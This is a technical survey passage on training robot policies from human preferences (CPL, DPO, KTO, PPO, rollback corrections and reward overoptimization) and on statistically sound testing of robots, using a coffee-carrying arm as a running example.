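*Contrastive preference learning* (CPL) can compare clips that start in different states. It assumes that people choose by regret, as Knox and colleagues proposed, and treats the log probability of an action as a measure of its advantage. The policy then predicts people's choices without a reward model:

P(chosen over rejected) = σ(α × (S_chosen − λ × S_rejected))

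S is the sum of the log probabilities of the actions in a clip, with later actions counting slightly less, and α sets the scale. Because advantage describes the quality of a decision, a lucky result doesn't distort what the robot learns as long as people judge the decision rather than its result.

The factor λ helps with the weakness in DPO's loss. At λ = 1, lowering both sums by 10 leaves the loss unchanged. At λ = 0.5, the same change lowers the difference by 5 and raises the loss, so training favours policies that keep both recorded clips reasonably likely.

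*Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback Without Reward Modeling* (Luu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) combined CPL with automatic labels in a method called PLARE. Google's Gemini received three frames from each of two clips and chose the clip in which the robot did the task better. On four simulated tasks with 10,000 comparisons each, the policies succeeded 70.0% of the time on average. Training a reward model on the same labels and then applying offline reinforcement learning gave 61.7%, and behaviour cloning gave 51.9%.

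Gemini got 20 to 30% of the labels wrong. With correct labels, CPL reached 78.3%, so the errors lowered the success rate by about eight percentage points. For each task, Luu and colleagues separately tuned a setting that limits overfitting. With one setting for all four tasks, PLARE's average would have been 68.7%, still higher than the reward model's. They tested on Meta-World, where policies trained on wrong rewards often do well too, so the comparison between methods is more informative than the success rates themselves.

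GRAPE (2024) stays closer to DPO. *RLinf-VLA* (2025) describes it as DPO on partial trajectories. GRAPE adds up the log-ratios over many steps and compares the totals. In the cup task, the decision to turn towards the laptop might take three steps out of 40, but the loss would push down the probability of all 40 actions by the same rule, including those in a perfect grasp. Wu and colleagues give this dilution as one reason their own method, which compares individual action chunks, did better. They add that long trajectories take so much memory that training has to skip some states.

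The evidence on GRAPE from other teams is mixed. In Wu and colleagues' tests, it beat DAgger on all four tasks with both VLAs they tried. In Xia and colleagues' simulations, it raised OpenVLA's average success rate only from 40.5% to 41.5%, and it made another VLA worse on both tasks they tested. Each team had its own method to promote and ran its own version of GRAPE.

### Using takeovers without pairs

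Xia and colleagues build on Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), a language-model method that needs only a label of desirable or undesirable on each example, rather than preference pairs. They label the robot's last ten actions before a person takes over as undesirable, and all other actions, whether the robot's or the person's, as desirable.

Training then tries to increase

- σ(log-ratio − z) for desirable actions
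- σ(z − log-ratio) for undesirable actions

where z is the KL divergence from the reference policy. A desirable action therefore has to become more likely by more than the policy has changed in general. To deal with the mismatch between bins and movements, the method converts the predicted bins back into movements. It gives a desirable action more weight when the policy's movement is far from it, and an undesirable action more weight when the policy's movement is close to it.

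The team collected 50 attempts with takeovers for each of four simulated tasks. The table shows average success rates.

| Method | Success |
|---|---|
| OpenVLA before this training | 40.5% |
| DAgger | 39.0% |
| DPO | 37.0% |
| GRAPE | 41.5% |
| KTO | 43.5% |
| Xia and colleagues' method | 48.0% |

DPO came last, but it trained on artificial mistakes. The data had no pairs of actions from the same state, so the team made rejected actions by adding random noise to the policy's own predictions. The result is stronger evidence that pairs are hard to get than that DPO's loss is at fault.

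They also trained a physical arm to fit a square onto a stick, using 20 attempts with takeovers. The arm succeeded in 85% of 20 trials, compared with 65% before this training and 75% with GRAPE. The lead over GRAPE was only two trials. The gain over the original policy was larger when the stick was in new positions, where success rose from 25% to 55%.

The ten-step rule is crude. The team recorded its demonstrations at 20 actions a second, so ten steps last half a second. If the laptop's owner takes over once the cup is above the keyboard, the method labels the last half-second of movement as undesirable and the earlier turn towards the laptop as desirable.

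### Rolling back to the mistake

Wu and colleagues create the missing pairs physically. When the robot makes a mistake, the operator triggers a rollback:

1. The robot rewinds to a point just before the mistake, which the operator chooses. The movement from there to the failure becomes the rejected trajectory.
2. A headset shows the operator the camera image from that moment, and the operator puts the objects back where they were.
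3. The operator demonstrates the right movement from the same point, which becomes the chosen trajectory.

The two trajectories share only their first state. For later states on the rejected path, the method generates an artificial correction, a smooth curve that joins the chosen path a little further on. For states on the chosen path, and for ordinary demonstrations, it uses the same action as both chosen and rejected, so the comparison cancels out and the policy only learns to copy that action.

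To avoid calculating probabilities, the method uses the flow-matching loss, which is low for actions that the policy tends to produce. The reward in DPO's formula becomes

r = (β/2) × (reference policy's loss − new policy's loss)

This is enough to run DPO on a flow-matching policy, but the results were very poor. The table shows success rates on a packing task after one round of training. "New positions" means the objects started in places the demonstrations didn't cover.

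| Training | Familiar positions | New positions |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 94% | 91% |
| Without extra copying | 88% | 81% |
| Only copying the corrections | 90% | 75% |
| DPO plus copying | 87% | 70% |
| DPO alone | 13% | 5% |

DPO always kept the reward for chosen actions above the reward for rejected ones, as its loss function is designed to do. But the reward for chosen actions fell to around −100, so the policy had moved far from both. A robot arm that drifts like this makes movements that nobody demonstrated, whereas a language model can still produce other acceptable sentences.

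The full method adds a penalty for each action:

penalty = −½ × (log σ(r) + log σ(−r))

This term is smallest at r = 0, where it equals 0.69, and rises to 50 at r = −100. DPO's own loss doesn't penalize the drift. It is almost zero for rewards of −100 and −110, the same as for +5 and −5.

After three rounds, the full method succeeded 96% of the time, averaged over four two-armed tasks and two VLAs. GRAPE reached 91%, the team's version of RECAP 92% and DAgger 84%. A version of DAgger that trained more often on the newest corrections reached 89%, so that schedule alone could account for about five points of the full method's twelve-point gain over DAgger. Each success rate comes from 300 attempts, far more than in most robot studies, but all on one type of robot.

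A rollback works for pen caps and USB plugs because the operator can put them back, but it can't undo coffee spilled on a laptop. The operator would have to stop the arm before the spill, so the rejected trajectory would end with the cup in the wrong place rather than with the spill.

### Folding styles and driving styles

These experiments all measure success, so they show that preference methods can teach a robot to do a task, but not that they can teach it how somebody wants the task done. Moletta, Welle and Kragic (2026) tested this in *Preference Aligned Visuomotor Diffusion Policies for Deformable Object Manipulation*. Two robot arms folded three kinds of garment, each in three styles. To teach each style, the team trained a reference policy on 100 demonstrations of another style, then gave it 60 demonstrations of the preferred style and 60 of the third, unwanted style.

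They compared DPO with KTO and with relative preference optimization (RPO), which compares every chosen example with every rejected one and gives more weight to pairs that look alike. They also combined KTO's single labels with RPO's weighting and called the result RKO. Scores run from 0 to 1, depending on how many steps of the preferred fold the robot completed. Averaging the nine published results for each method, from ten runs each, gives

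| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Copying the preferred demonstrations | 0.56 |
| DPO | 0.55 |
| RPO | 0.61 |
| KTO | 0.66 |
| RKO | 0.69 |

DPO did no better than copying, despite the paper's statement that the preference methods consistently outperform copying. RKO did better, though the gap between RKO and KTO could easily be chance, because ten runs of one policy often varied by about 0.3. RKO's lead over copying is more convincing, but part of it may come from extra data, since the preference methods also used 160 demonstrations of the same garment in other styles.

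Moletta and colleagues point out that developers could reuse old demonstrations as rejected examples. This assumes the user dislikes the old style. Someone who merely prefers the sleeves folded first may not want the robot to avoid every movement used in the other way of folding.

Driving suits the original DPO much better. *VL-DPO* (Xu, Jerfel and colleagues, 2026) used a model that plans a car's next five seconds as a series of tokens, so the probability of each plan is easy to compute. The model can plan many routes from one recorded moment, because no car has to drive them. In each scene, it proposed 12 routes and Gemini picked the best, which gave 11 pairs with exactly the same starting point.

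People had already scored some routes in each scene from 0 to 10, and the team rated the model by how well its plans matched the routes people liked. The table shows the average score.

| Training | Rater score |
|---|---|
| None after pretraining | 7.29 |
| DPO with Gemini's choices | 7.44 |
| Copying the route people rated highest | 7.84 |
| Copying, then DPO with human rankings | 8.01 |
| Copying, then DPO with Gemini's choices | 8.16 |

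Copying produced nearly two-thirds of the total improvement, and DPO helped most when added to copying. DPO alone increased the average distance between the planned routes and the one people liked best from 3.1 metres to 3.8. Gemini's choices gave a higher score than human rankings, but each scene had 11 pairs from Gemini and only three from people, so Gemini's judgements weren't necessarily better. The plans never controlled a car, so the test didn't measure how other drivers would have reacted.

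DPO works almost unchanged on planners that output tokens and can propose several plans for the same moment. On physical robot arms, developers need to create preference pairs or find a substitute for them, and they also need to keep the policy from drifting.

### Staying close to the reference policy

Language-model developers penalize KL divergence from a reference model to preserve what the model already knows, and robots benefit from this too. Xia and colleagues trained OpenVLA on scenes with changed positions, backgrounds or textures, then tested it on the original scenes. Its average success rate fell from 39% to 31% with DAgger, which has no such penalty, but stayed at 39% with KTO and rose to 45% with their own method. GRAPE and DPO also compare the policy with a reference, but the success rate still fell to 35% with GRAPE and 33% with DPO, so a reference isn't enough by itself to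 preserve performance.

The penalty preserves the reference policy's unwanted behaviour as well as its skills. Suppose the reference policy takes the detour around the laptop only 5% of the time, and the owner's reward for the detour is one point higher. The formula for the best policy then gives a detour share of only 13% at β = 1, compared with 89% at β = 0.2. A developer who sets β high to avoid strange movements will mostly keep the route the owner dislikes. Adding some demonstrations of the detour first would help, as Xu and colleagues did with the best-rated routes.

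KL divergence also measures changes in the probabilities of actions rather than their effects. Lowering the cup's path by two centimetres may hardly change the divergence if the reference policy already varies that much, but it could make the cup hit the laptop's screen. A robot still needs separate limits on force, speed and distance.

Some methods for language models drop the reference policy to save memory. Wulff, Tavella and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Hierarchical Vision-Language-Action Models Through Explicit Language-Action Alignment*, used one called SimPO, which trains the model to give chosen outputs a higher average log probability per token than rejected ones, by a minimum margin. The robot's performance was comparable to that of full supervised training. But they applied SimPO to the part of the system that writes instructions such as "move the green circle near to the green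 star", while a separate network produced the movements, so their result shows that SimPO works on text inside a robot. Dropping the reference policy for the movements themselves looks risky, given that plain DPO collapsed in Wu and colleagues' experiment.

### Learning by trial and error with PPO

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is the reinforcement learning method used to train InstructGPT. It runs the current policy, estimates the advantage of each action, makes a small update and then collects new attempts. The policy can therefore learn from the results of new actions, whereas DPO can only learn from recorded behaviour.

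Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, compared PPO, DPO and group relative policy optimization (GRPO) on OpenVLA. GRPO, which developers often use to train language models on mathematics, compares each attempt with the average of a group and so needs no value network. PPO performed best in a simulated pick-and-place task. It also performed better than supervised training with unfamiliar objects and instructions, and with changes such as an object moving during the attempt. PPO and supervised training performed about equally well with unfamiliar backgrounds and textures.

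Liu and colleagues suggest that GRPO struggles because every action changes the situation for the next one, which may make its estimates unstable. They suggest two causes for DPO's difficulties: the reward is given only for completing stages of the task, which makes many attempts hard to tell apart, and the recorded data differs from the situations the robot encounters when it acts. These are guesses, based on one task and two training runs per method. Other teams have used GRPO on robots successfully, as in SimpleVLA-RL, which *RLinf-VLA* cites for better efficiency and performance.

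PPO needed changes to run on such a large model. Sharing almost the whole VLA with the value network, which adds only three small layers, cut memory use from 81 to 44 gigabytes. A warm-up on 140 demonstrations halved the number of simulated steps. Training took about 42 hours on one graphics processor.

PPO has the same problem as DPO with flow-matching policies, because it also compares the probabilities of actions under the old and new policies. *RLinf-VLA* credits a method called π_RL with first applying this type of training to flow-matching policies.

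PPO is far less practical on physical robots because it discards its data after each update. Training on 10,000 attempts of 30 seconds each would take a single arm 83 hours, plus time for someone to reset the scene. Even in simulation, *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the online training as significantly more expensive than supervised training. Amin and colleagues found that PPO performed much worse than RECAP on logged attempts from a real robot. Han and colleagues showed that methods that make better use of each attempt can learn on a physical arm in under an hour.

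The reward in Liu and colleagues' study came from the simulator, which can check whether an object is in the right place. PPO would optimize a reward learned from people's comparisons just as strongly, including any mistakes in that reward.

### Picking the best of several actions

A language model can generate several answers and show the user the one that a reward model, or *verifier*, scores highest. This *best-of-n sampling* requires no further training. A robot can sample several action chunks in the same way, but it can carry out only one, so the verifier has to score each movement before it happens, whereas a text answer is already complete when the verifier scores it.

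Predicting the results is easier for a car's route, because it can be drawn on a map. When Xu and colleagues had Gemini pick one of the 12 routes, its choice was on average 2.95 metres from the route people liked best, compared with 3.19 metres for the route the planner ranked most likely. The rater score rose by only 1%, from 7.23 to 7.30. Training on the same kind of choices worked much better when the team combined it with copying, and it means the car doesn't have to wait for a large model on the road.

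Sampling also can't select a movement that the policy never generates. If the coffee arm plans a detour 5% of the time, 12 samples include at least one detour with probability 1 − 0.95^12 = 0.46. Even a perfect verifier would have to approve a crossing, or stop the arm, more than half the time. The method is most useful when the policy already produces good movements fairly often and the verifier can predict which movements will be bad.

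### How far to optimize a learned reward

With any of these methods, more optimization can eventually make behaviour worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this for language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, then optimized language models against those smaller models.

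The true score first rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, it followed

- best-of-n sampling: d × (a − b × d)
- reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × log d)

where a and b depend on the reward model. For example, with a = 1 and b = 0.25, best-of-n sampling reaches its highest true score, 1, at d = 2. At d = 4 the score is back to 0 and all the benefit has gone. The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling is log n − (n − 1)/n, so in this example the peak comes at about 150 samples. Twelve samples correspond to d = 1.25, safely below it.

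Larger reward models and more comparisons delayed the decline in true score, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were hardly better than chance. A penalty on KL divergence worked like stopping training early. It limited how far the policy moved from its starting point but did not improve the true score at a given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

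Skipping the reward model doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that DPO and similar methods follow the same curve as reinforcement learning. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) adds the number of comparisons M and finds that the best achievable performance grows roughly as

√(the smaller of log M and K)

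where K is the KL divergence allowed. Once K exceeds log M, moving further from the reference brings no more benefit. More data raise this limit very slowly. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises performance by only about 41%.

These numbers are a poor guide for robot developers. A threshold of 2,000 comparisons would rule out much of the work on robots, but Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots well with 700, and a robot that only has to learn the weights of a few known features needs even fewer. Tien and colleagues' reward models, however, went wrong despite more than 50,000 comparisons, because more comparisons don't help if all the clips contain the same misleading cue.

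Gao and colleagues track one average score, which eventually falls, but in Luo and colleagues' drawer experiments, success and wrong-object failures rose together. A developer who waited for the success rate to fall would therefore have stopped too late.

### Slow trials, long videos and bystanders

A robot makes one attempt at a time and its mistakes may last, whereas a language model can produce thousands of answers in parallel and a bad one can be deleted. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) describes failures on physical hardware as slow to identify and costly to recover from. The company builds simulated worlds for training robots, so it benefits from this claim, but the rollbacks and scene resets in the experiments above support it.

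Judging robot videos also takes longer than judging text. Annotators can skim a text answer, but a 30-second video may show the robot's only mistake, such as tipping a cup, for just half a second. Watching 10,000 pairs of such videos side by side at normal speed would take 83 hours. Gemini labelled 10,000 pairs for Luu and colleagues in about ten hours, but it used only three frames per clip, too few to tell whether the arm jerked or came too close to somebody.

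Robots can also harm people other than their users. A chatbot user can usually ignore a bad answer, but if the coffee arm tries a new route, it may spill hot coffee on a colleague who never chose to take part and whose preferences nobody asked about. This risk favours methods that learn from logs, takeovers or simulation over unrestricted trial and error. It is also a reason to ask the people near the robot about their preferences, as well as its owner.

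### Will robot learning follow language models?

Vedder, in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, argues that robot learning will follow the same path as language models. In his account, language models first imitated huge amounts of web text, then smaller sets of carefully chosen examples. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers came last and now takes most of the computing power. He places robot learning between the first two stages and describes it as "science rich and data poor".

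He cites OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as evidence that robots are developing the same way. It learned from teleoperation and from videos filmed from a person's viewpoint, and it can control robots in basic tasks without further training. He expects imitation to fall short on reliability, as it did with text, because people can't keep correcting robots on every new task. He proposes turning real scenes into simulations, training a policy there with reinforcement learning and transferring it to the real robot. He has "a high degree of confidence" that this approach will win.

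Others see larger differences. Lorica (2026), in *I changed my mind about world models*, notes that robots lack the vast stores of experience available to language models, and that building a simulation with the properties that determine success takes a lot of work. Lee (2026), in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, describes a humanoid from the company Figure that learned to walk in simulation and then walked in reality without any changes, but he adds that the same strategy works less well for many other tasks. Moletta and colleagues folded every garment on real robots partly because cloth is still difficult to simulate accurately.

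Much of the disagreement is about whether simulators will become good enough at modelling cloth, liquids and contact between objects. The results with PPO support Vedder's view for tasks that simulators already model well. For other tasks, the more successful methods have relied on people correcting a physical robot.

Better simulation would not determine what to reward. The last stage in Vedder's history works because a program can check a mathematical answer. A simulator can similarly check whether the cup arrived full, but it cannot determine which route the owner prefers, so robots would still need comparisons, corrections or comments to learn that part of the reward.

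Simulation could make human comparisons of robot routes easier to collect, because people can compare simulated routes without risking a spill. But they may judge a route differently on a screen than when the robot's arm is moving past their elbow, so a developer would have to repeat some comparisons beside the real robot.

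## Testing whether the robot does what people want

Watching the real arm from the desk can also settle whether an office manager should accept the coffee robot. The developer's success rate leaves out the laptop, the person at the desk and any help the robot received, so the manager needs a test that covers them. The manager should write the scoring rules before the first attempt, because it is tempting to count a near miss as a success after seeing it.

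### A test procedure

The manager can proceed in five steps:

1. Write down what the robot must achieve and how it must behave on the way.
2. Prepare a list of starting layouts and use the same ones for every policy.
3. Have somebody else choose which policy runs, so that the judge doesn't know.
4. Record the result, every takeover and the time of each attempt.
5. Decide in advance how many attempts to make and how many must succeed.

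For the coffee arm, the requirements might be these.

| Aspect | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Result | The cup stands at the far end within 30 seconds, still full |
| Harm | Nothing spills, and the arm touches only the cup |
| Route | The cup never passes over the laptop |
| Distance | The arm stays as far from the person as that person asked |
| Help | Nobody takes over or presses the stop button |

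An attempt passes only if it meets all five requirements, but the manager should record the result for each requirement separately, because spilling and crossing the laptop need different fixes. For trade-offs, such as how long a detour is worth taking, the manager can show people two attempts and ask which they prefer.

The exact wording of the success criterion can decide the outcome of a test. In *RoboColosseum*, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a policy that had to close a laptop. It at least nearly closed the lid in 24 of 25 attempts, but closed it fully in only 7. Its success rate was therefore 28%, but would have been 96% if nearly closing the lid had counted.

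Each layout specifies the lighting and where the cup, laptop and person are. Tape on the desk helps people restore the layout. Two policies being compared should take turns in each layout, so that a worn gripper or fading daylight affects both similarly.

If a supervisor takes over during an attempt, it should count as a failure even if the cup arrives, because a quick supervisor can otherwise make a poor policy look good. Nguyen and colleagues let evaluators stop any attempt that might cause damage, and scored each stopped attempt as a failure with no progress. Supervisors also need a written rule for when to take over, such as whenever the cup comes within 10 centimetres of the laptop. Without one, they may treat policies differently, like the people who withheld necessary corrections from the worse of two robots.

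Average times can mislead if they include only successes, since a robot that fails in every difficult layout will then look fast. Measuring successful attempts per hour avoids this problem.

### What 17 successes in 20 prove

Suppose the arm passes 17 of 20 attempts, or 85%. Robots with quite different true success rates could easily have produced the same count. The Wilson interval, which *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) uses for its own trials, gives the range of plausible rates:

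(p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of attempts, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.85 and n = 20, the interval runs from 64% to 95%, so the arm might fail on as few as one trip in 20 or on more than one in three.

Even 20 successes in 20 attempts can't show that a robot succeeds more than 85% of the time. According to *Physical AI* (2026), the lower end of the confidence interval for that result is 83.2%.

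To tell two policies apart, the manager needs roughly this many attempts with each:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For 85% and 95%,

n = 7.84 × (0.1275 + 0.0475) / 0.01 = 137

Telling two policies apart can take about 140 attempts per policy. At two minutes per attempt, including the reset, testing both takes more than nine hours. Success rates nearer to 50% are harder to tell apart. *Physical AI* gives a figure of about 356 attempts per policy to distinguish 60% from 70%.

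Comparing one robot with a fixed requirement takes fewer attempts than comparing two robots. If the manager will accept the arm only when its true success rate is clearly above 85%, at least 75 of 80 attempts must succeed for the whole Wilson interval to lie above 85%. A robot with a true success rate of 95% would pass this test 79% of the time, and one with a true rate of 85% would pass only about 1% of the time.

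Testing for rare harms requires more attempts. If the cup never crosses the laptop in n attempts, the true rate of crossings could still be as high as about 3/n. That limit is almost 4% after 80 attempts and 1% after 300.

Many robot studies make far fewer attempts. *RoboLab* (2026) notes that with 10 attempts, a success rate near 50% is uncertain by about 30 percentage points either way. It recommends at least 100 attempts per task to detect differences smaller than 10 points, though by the formula above, even 100 would often miss them.

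The number of attempts matters as much as the success rate. In an example from *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024), one policy succeeded in 15 of 18 attempts and another in 11 of 17, a gap of more than 18 percentage points. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) notes that with a gap of this size and 20 attempts per policy, there is still more than a one in ten chance that the lower-scoring policy is better.

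Graded scores can reduce the number of attempts a test needs. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* cites a comparison that needed 80 attempts when researchers scored only success or failure, but 18 when they scored progress on a continuous scale. The manager could measure how many centimetres the cup stays from the laptop instead of only counting crossings. Some statistical tests also let people stop early once the evidence is strong enough. With an ordinary test, stopping as soon as the results look good makes the robot more likely to pass by luck.

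These calculations assume that attempts don't affect one another. If nobody resets the desk between trips, one misplaced cup can spoil the next five. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), which simulates factory work without resets, therefore advises treating each whole run as the unit of analysis or accounting for the dependence between jobs within a run.

### Blind comparisons at many sites

A single desk can't show how a policy handles other places and tasks. Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *RoboArena*, spread their tests over seven universities that had the same type of arm. Each test went as follows:

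1. A central server chose two of seven policies at random and didn't name them.
2. The evaluator arranged any scene and wrote any instruction.
3. Both policies attempted the task in turn, from closely matched starting positions.
4. The evaluator scored each policy's progress from 0 to 100, chose the better one and explained why.

The team collected 612 comparisons and turned them into a ranking. The ordinary Bradley-Terry model gives each policy one ability score and ignores the difficulty of the task. Atreya and colleagues estimated difficulty as well. In simplified form, their model is

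P(A beats B) = P(A succeeds) × (1 − P(B succeeds))

If policy A succeeds 90% of the time on an easy task and policy B 60%, the probability that A succeeds and B fails is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. On a hard task with success rates of 10% and 2%, that probability falls to about 0.10. A tie on a hard task is therefore weak evidence that the two policies are equally good.

To check the ranking from blind comparisons, evaluators also ran the other five policies on every task, for 4,284 attempts in all. The blind ranking matched the full ranking from all these attempts better than a conventional test did, with 17 fixed tasks and 44 attempts per policy. About 100 comparisons were enough for a good match. But the blind comparisons had an advantage, because the full ranking included their attempts. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* also criticises the study for not reporting confidence intervals.

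In 11% of the comparisons, the evaluator's preference disagreed with the progress scores. Often both policies had made equal progress, but one had moved more decisively or succeeded on the first try. Evaluators could use any standard they liked, so their preferences reflect how the robot moved as well as what it achieved. But they were testing a robot at a university, and may want different things from someone who works beside one every day.

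Nguyen and colleagues ran 5,699 blind comparisons of five VLAs and three general-purpose AI models at 124 sites, including homes, offices and food courts. On average, a ranking from about 1,100 comparisons ordered 90% of policy pairs the same way as the full data, and reaching 95% took about 4,800. When the system concentrated on the most uncertain pairs, 400 to 500 comparisons were enough for 90%.

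A robot can rank high and still be unacceptable. MolmoAct2 came first among the five VLAs in all six task categories, but its success rates were only 6 to 13%. The office manager therefore needs a minimum acceptable score as well as a ranking.

### Rating a car's planned route

Nobody can safely restage a near-collision to test each new driving policy. In *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) instead had people rate possible routes through recorded scenes. Their dataset contains 4,021 rare situations, such as animals or furniture on the road, from the logs of the self-driving car company Waymo.

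For each rated scene, trained raters picked three computer-generated routes covering the next five seconds. Every route started with 10 points. Raters took off 2 points for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 point for unnecessary braking or inefficiency. They took off more if several problems occurred together.

A new plan gets its score from the rated routes near it:

score = rating × 0.1^max(d − 1, 0)

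Here d is the plan's distance from a rated route, divided by the distance allowed. At speeds above about 40 km/h, a plan gets the route's full rating if it is within 1.8 metres sideways and 7.2 metres lengthways of the route after five seconds. A plan that exceeds the limits by 20% on a route rated 10 scores 10 × 0.1^0.2 = 6.3. The method takes the best score from the three routes, averages the results at three and five seconds, and raises any score below 4 to 4.

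Researchers had more often measured the average distance between a plan and the recorded drive. That penalises a car for passing an obstacle on the right if the recorded car passed it on the left, even when both routes are good. (The recordings include automated driving too, so they aren't purely a record of human choices.)

Across 19 policies entered by different teams, how closely a policy matched the recorded drives was only mildly correlated with how highly its driving was rated. WayNet was among the closest to the recordings, with an average distance of 2.8 metres, but was rated well below most others. HMVLM was further from the recordings than many entries but had one of the highest ratings, 7.74.

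The minimum score of 4 hides serious mistakes. In one scene, every rated route turned left and the policy's plan turned right, but the plan got a 4. A plan that exactly followed a route rated 1 would also get a 4. An acceptance test should therefore count dangerous plans separately. The plans also never controlled a car, and the raters applied fixed criteria, so a high score doesn't show that a passenger would enjoy the ride.

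### Wishes that nobody states

People who ask a robot for coffee rarely tell it not to carry the cup over a laptop. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) introduced the ASIMOV benchmark to test such common-sense limits, including keeping a wine glass upright and not putting a soft toy on a hot stove. A model receives a situation and an instruction, and judges whether following the instruction would be undesirable. The best version, which used an automatically written list of rules, agreed with people 84.3% of the time.

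*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) extended the benchmark with scenes based on hospital injury reports and on robots' physical limits. The table gives some results for models available in September 2025.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Name the likeliest injury in a written scene | 92.3% correct, averaged over three leading models |
| Judge how an action would change the risk | 74% correct for the top models |
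| Find the last moment to prevent an injury in a video | Within half a second in 56% of videos for Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Point only to objects that the robot's stated limits allow | Violations in 38.6% to 75% of cases, depending on the model |

The models were much better at identifying danger in a written description than at applying that knowledge to a picture and a particular robot. Two of the three leading models were also 27 and 40 percentage points less accurate at recognising risks in video than in text.

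In July 2026, Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics ER 2, which plans a robot's steps and passes the movements to a vision-language-action (VLA) model. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that it outperforms its predecessor and other leading models at following safety instructions and detecting nearby people. The model also stopped a humanoid robot when a person was close and resumed work once the area was clear. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) announced another benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests whether a planning model refuses unsafe actions, recognises impossible tasks and asks a person for help when uncertain. Google DeepMind makes both the models and these benchmarks, so independent tests would be useful.

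The questions in the first two versions of ASIMOV test a model's judgement but not how well it controls a robot's movements. A model may answer correctly that coffee damages laptops and still steer a robot's arm into a laptop. Jindal and colleagues also removed scenes on which their raters disagreed too much, which makes the answers reliable but leaves out preferences that differ from person to person.

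An office manager can run a physical test of whether a robot has learned to keep liquid away from electronics without being told. The manager puts a broken laptop on the desk and asks the robot to carry a cup of water, without mentioning the laptop. The manager then repeats the trip with an empty cup, and again with a full cup and a wooden board in place of the laptop. If the robot has learned the preference, it should go around the laptop when the cup is full and take the direct route in the other two cases. A robot that takes the detour every time may only have copied a path. One that takes it only when told to can follow the rule but hasn't learned to apply it unprompted.

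### Three controls

A robot can pass these tests for reasons that won't hold later. Three controls help to find out why it passed.

| Control | Failure it exposes |
|---|---|
| Train again with a constant reward | The learned reward contributed nothing |
| Move to new rooms | The policy or reward relies on details of the training room |
| Test with people who gave no training data | The robot learned its teachers' preferences, not its users' |

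To check whether the learned reward affects the robot's behaviour, the developer trains a second policy on the same log, with the same method and number of steps, but replaces every reward with one fixed number. The manager then tests both policies in the same layouts without knowing which is which. If the original policy takes the detour that protects the laptop in 90% of attempts and the control does so in 88%, the robot probably learned the detour from the recorded behaviour rather than the reward, since a log of mostly good behaviour can produce a good policy whatever the reward. A policy trained with the learned reward might then fail to protect the laptop once the log includes fast crossings, even if that reward is highly accurate on held-out judgements.

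The test should compare how the policies do the task as well as how often they succeed, and it needs enough attempts. With 20 attempts per policy, it would miss a real difference between success rates of 85% and 95% about four times in five. A policy trained directly on people's comparisons has no separate reward to replace, but the developer can instead randomly shuffle people's answers in the training data.

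The manager tests the robot in new rooms, at desks where nobody recorded training data and where the lighting and laptop are different. If performance drops, the manager can change one detail at a time to find the cause.

*RoboColosseum* shows why testing a robot in one familiar room isn't enough. After training on 100 demonstrations per task recorded at the test site, π0.5 succeeded in 84% of attempts with one type of arm and came first among the five VLAs. It came last in the blind comparisons with that arm, where tasks and places varied and policies got no task-specific training. The tasks and versions of the policy also differed, so the change of place doesn't explain the whole reversal. For another type of arm, Nguyen and colleagues repeatedly split the sites into two random halves. The rankings from the two halves agreed on only 59% of pairs of policies, when chance would give 50%.

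Several rooms are worth more than many attempts in one. If attempts in the same room have correlated results, the effective number of attempts is

n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where m is the number of attempts per room and ρ is the correlation. With ρ = 0.2, eight attempts in each of ten rooms are worth only 80/2.4 = 33 independent ones. Two attempts in each of 40 rooms are worth 67.

The manager recruits people who gave no demonstrations, comparisons or corrections and didn't help build the robot. Each person sits at the desk while the robot runs the new policy and the reference policy in random order, without labels. They then say which one they would rather work beside and whether they would accept that one at all.

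Because users' preferences vary, the manager should report how many people accept the robot, not just their average rating. If 16 of 20 people give it 5 out of 5 and the other four give it 1, the average is 4.2, although one person in five strongly dislikes it. Extra trips for the same 20 people don't enlarge the sample, so if 17 of them accept the robot, the interval for the share of other people who would accept it is still 64% to 95%.

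A robot that adapts to each user needs one more comparison. Each new person teaches it briefly, then watches two versions, one trained on their own answers and one trained on somebody else's, and chooses the one they prefer without knowing which is which. If people choose their own version only half the time, the robot hasn't adapted to anything they care about.

People may also change their minds after a week with the robot, so the manager should repeat the test. According to *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), no benchmark yet measures whether real robots do what real users intend across several sessions.
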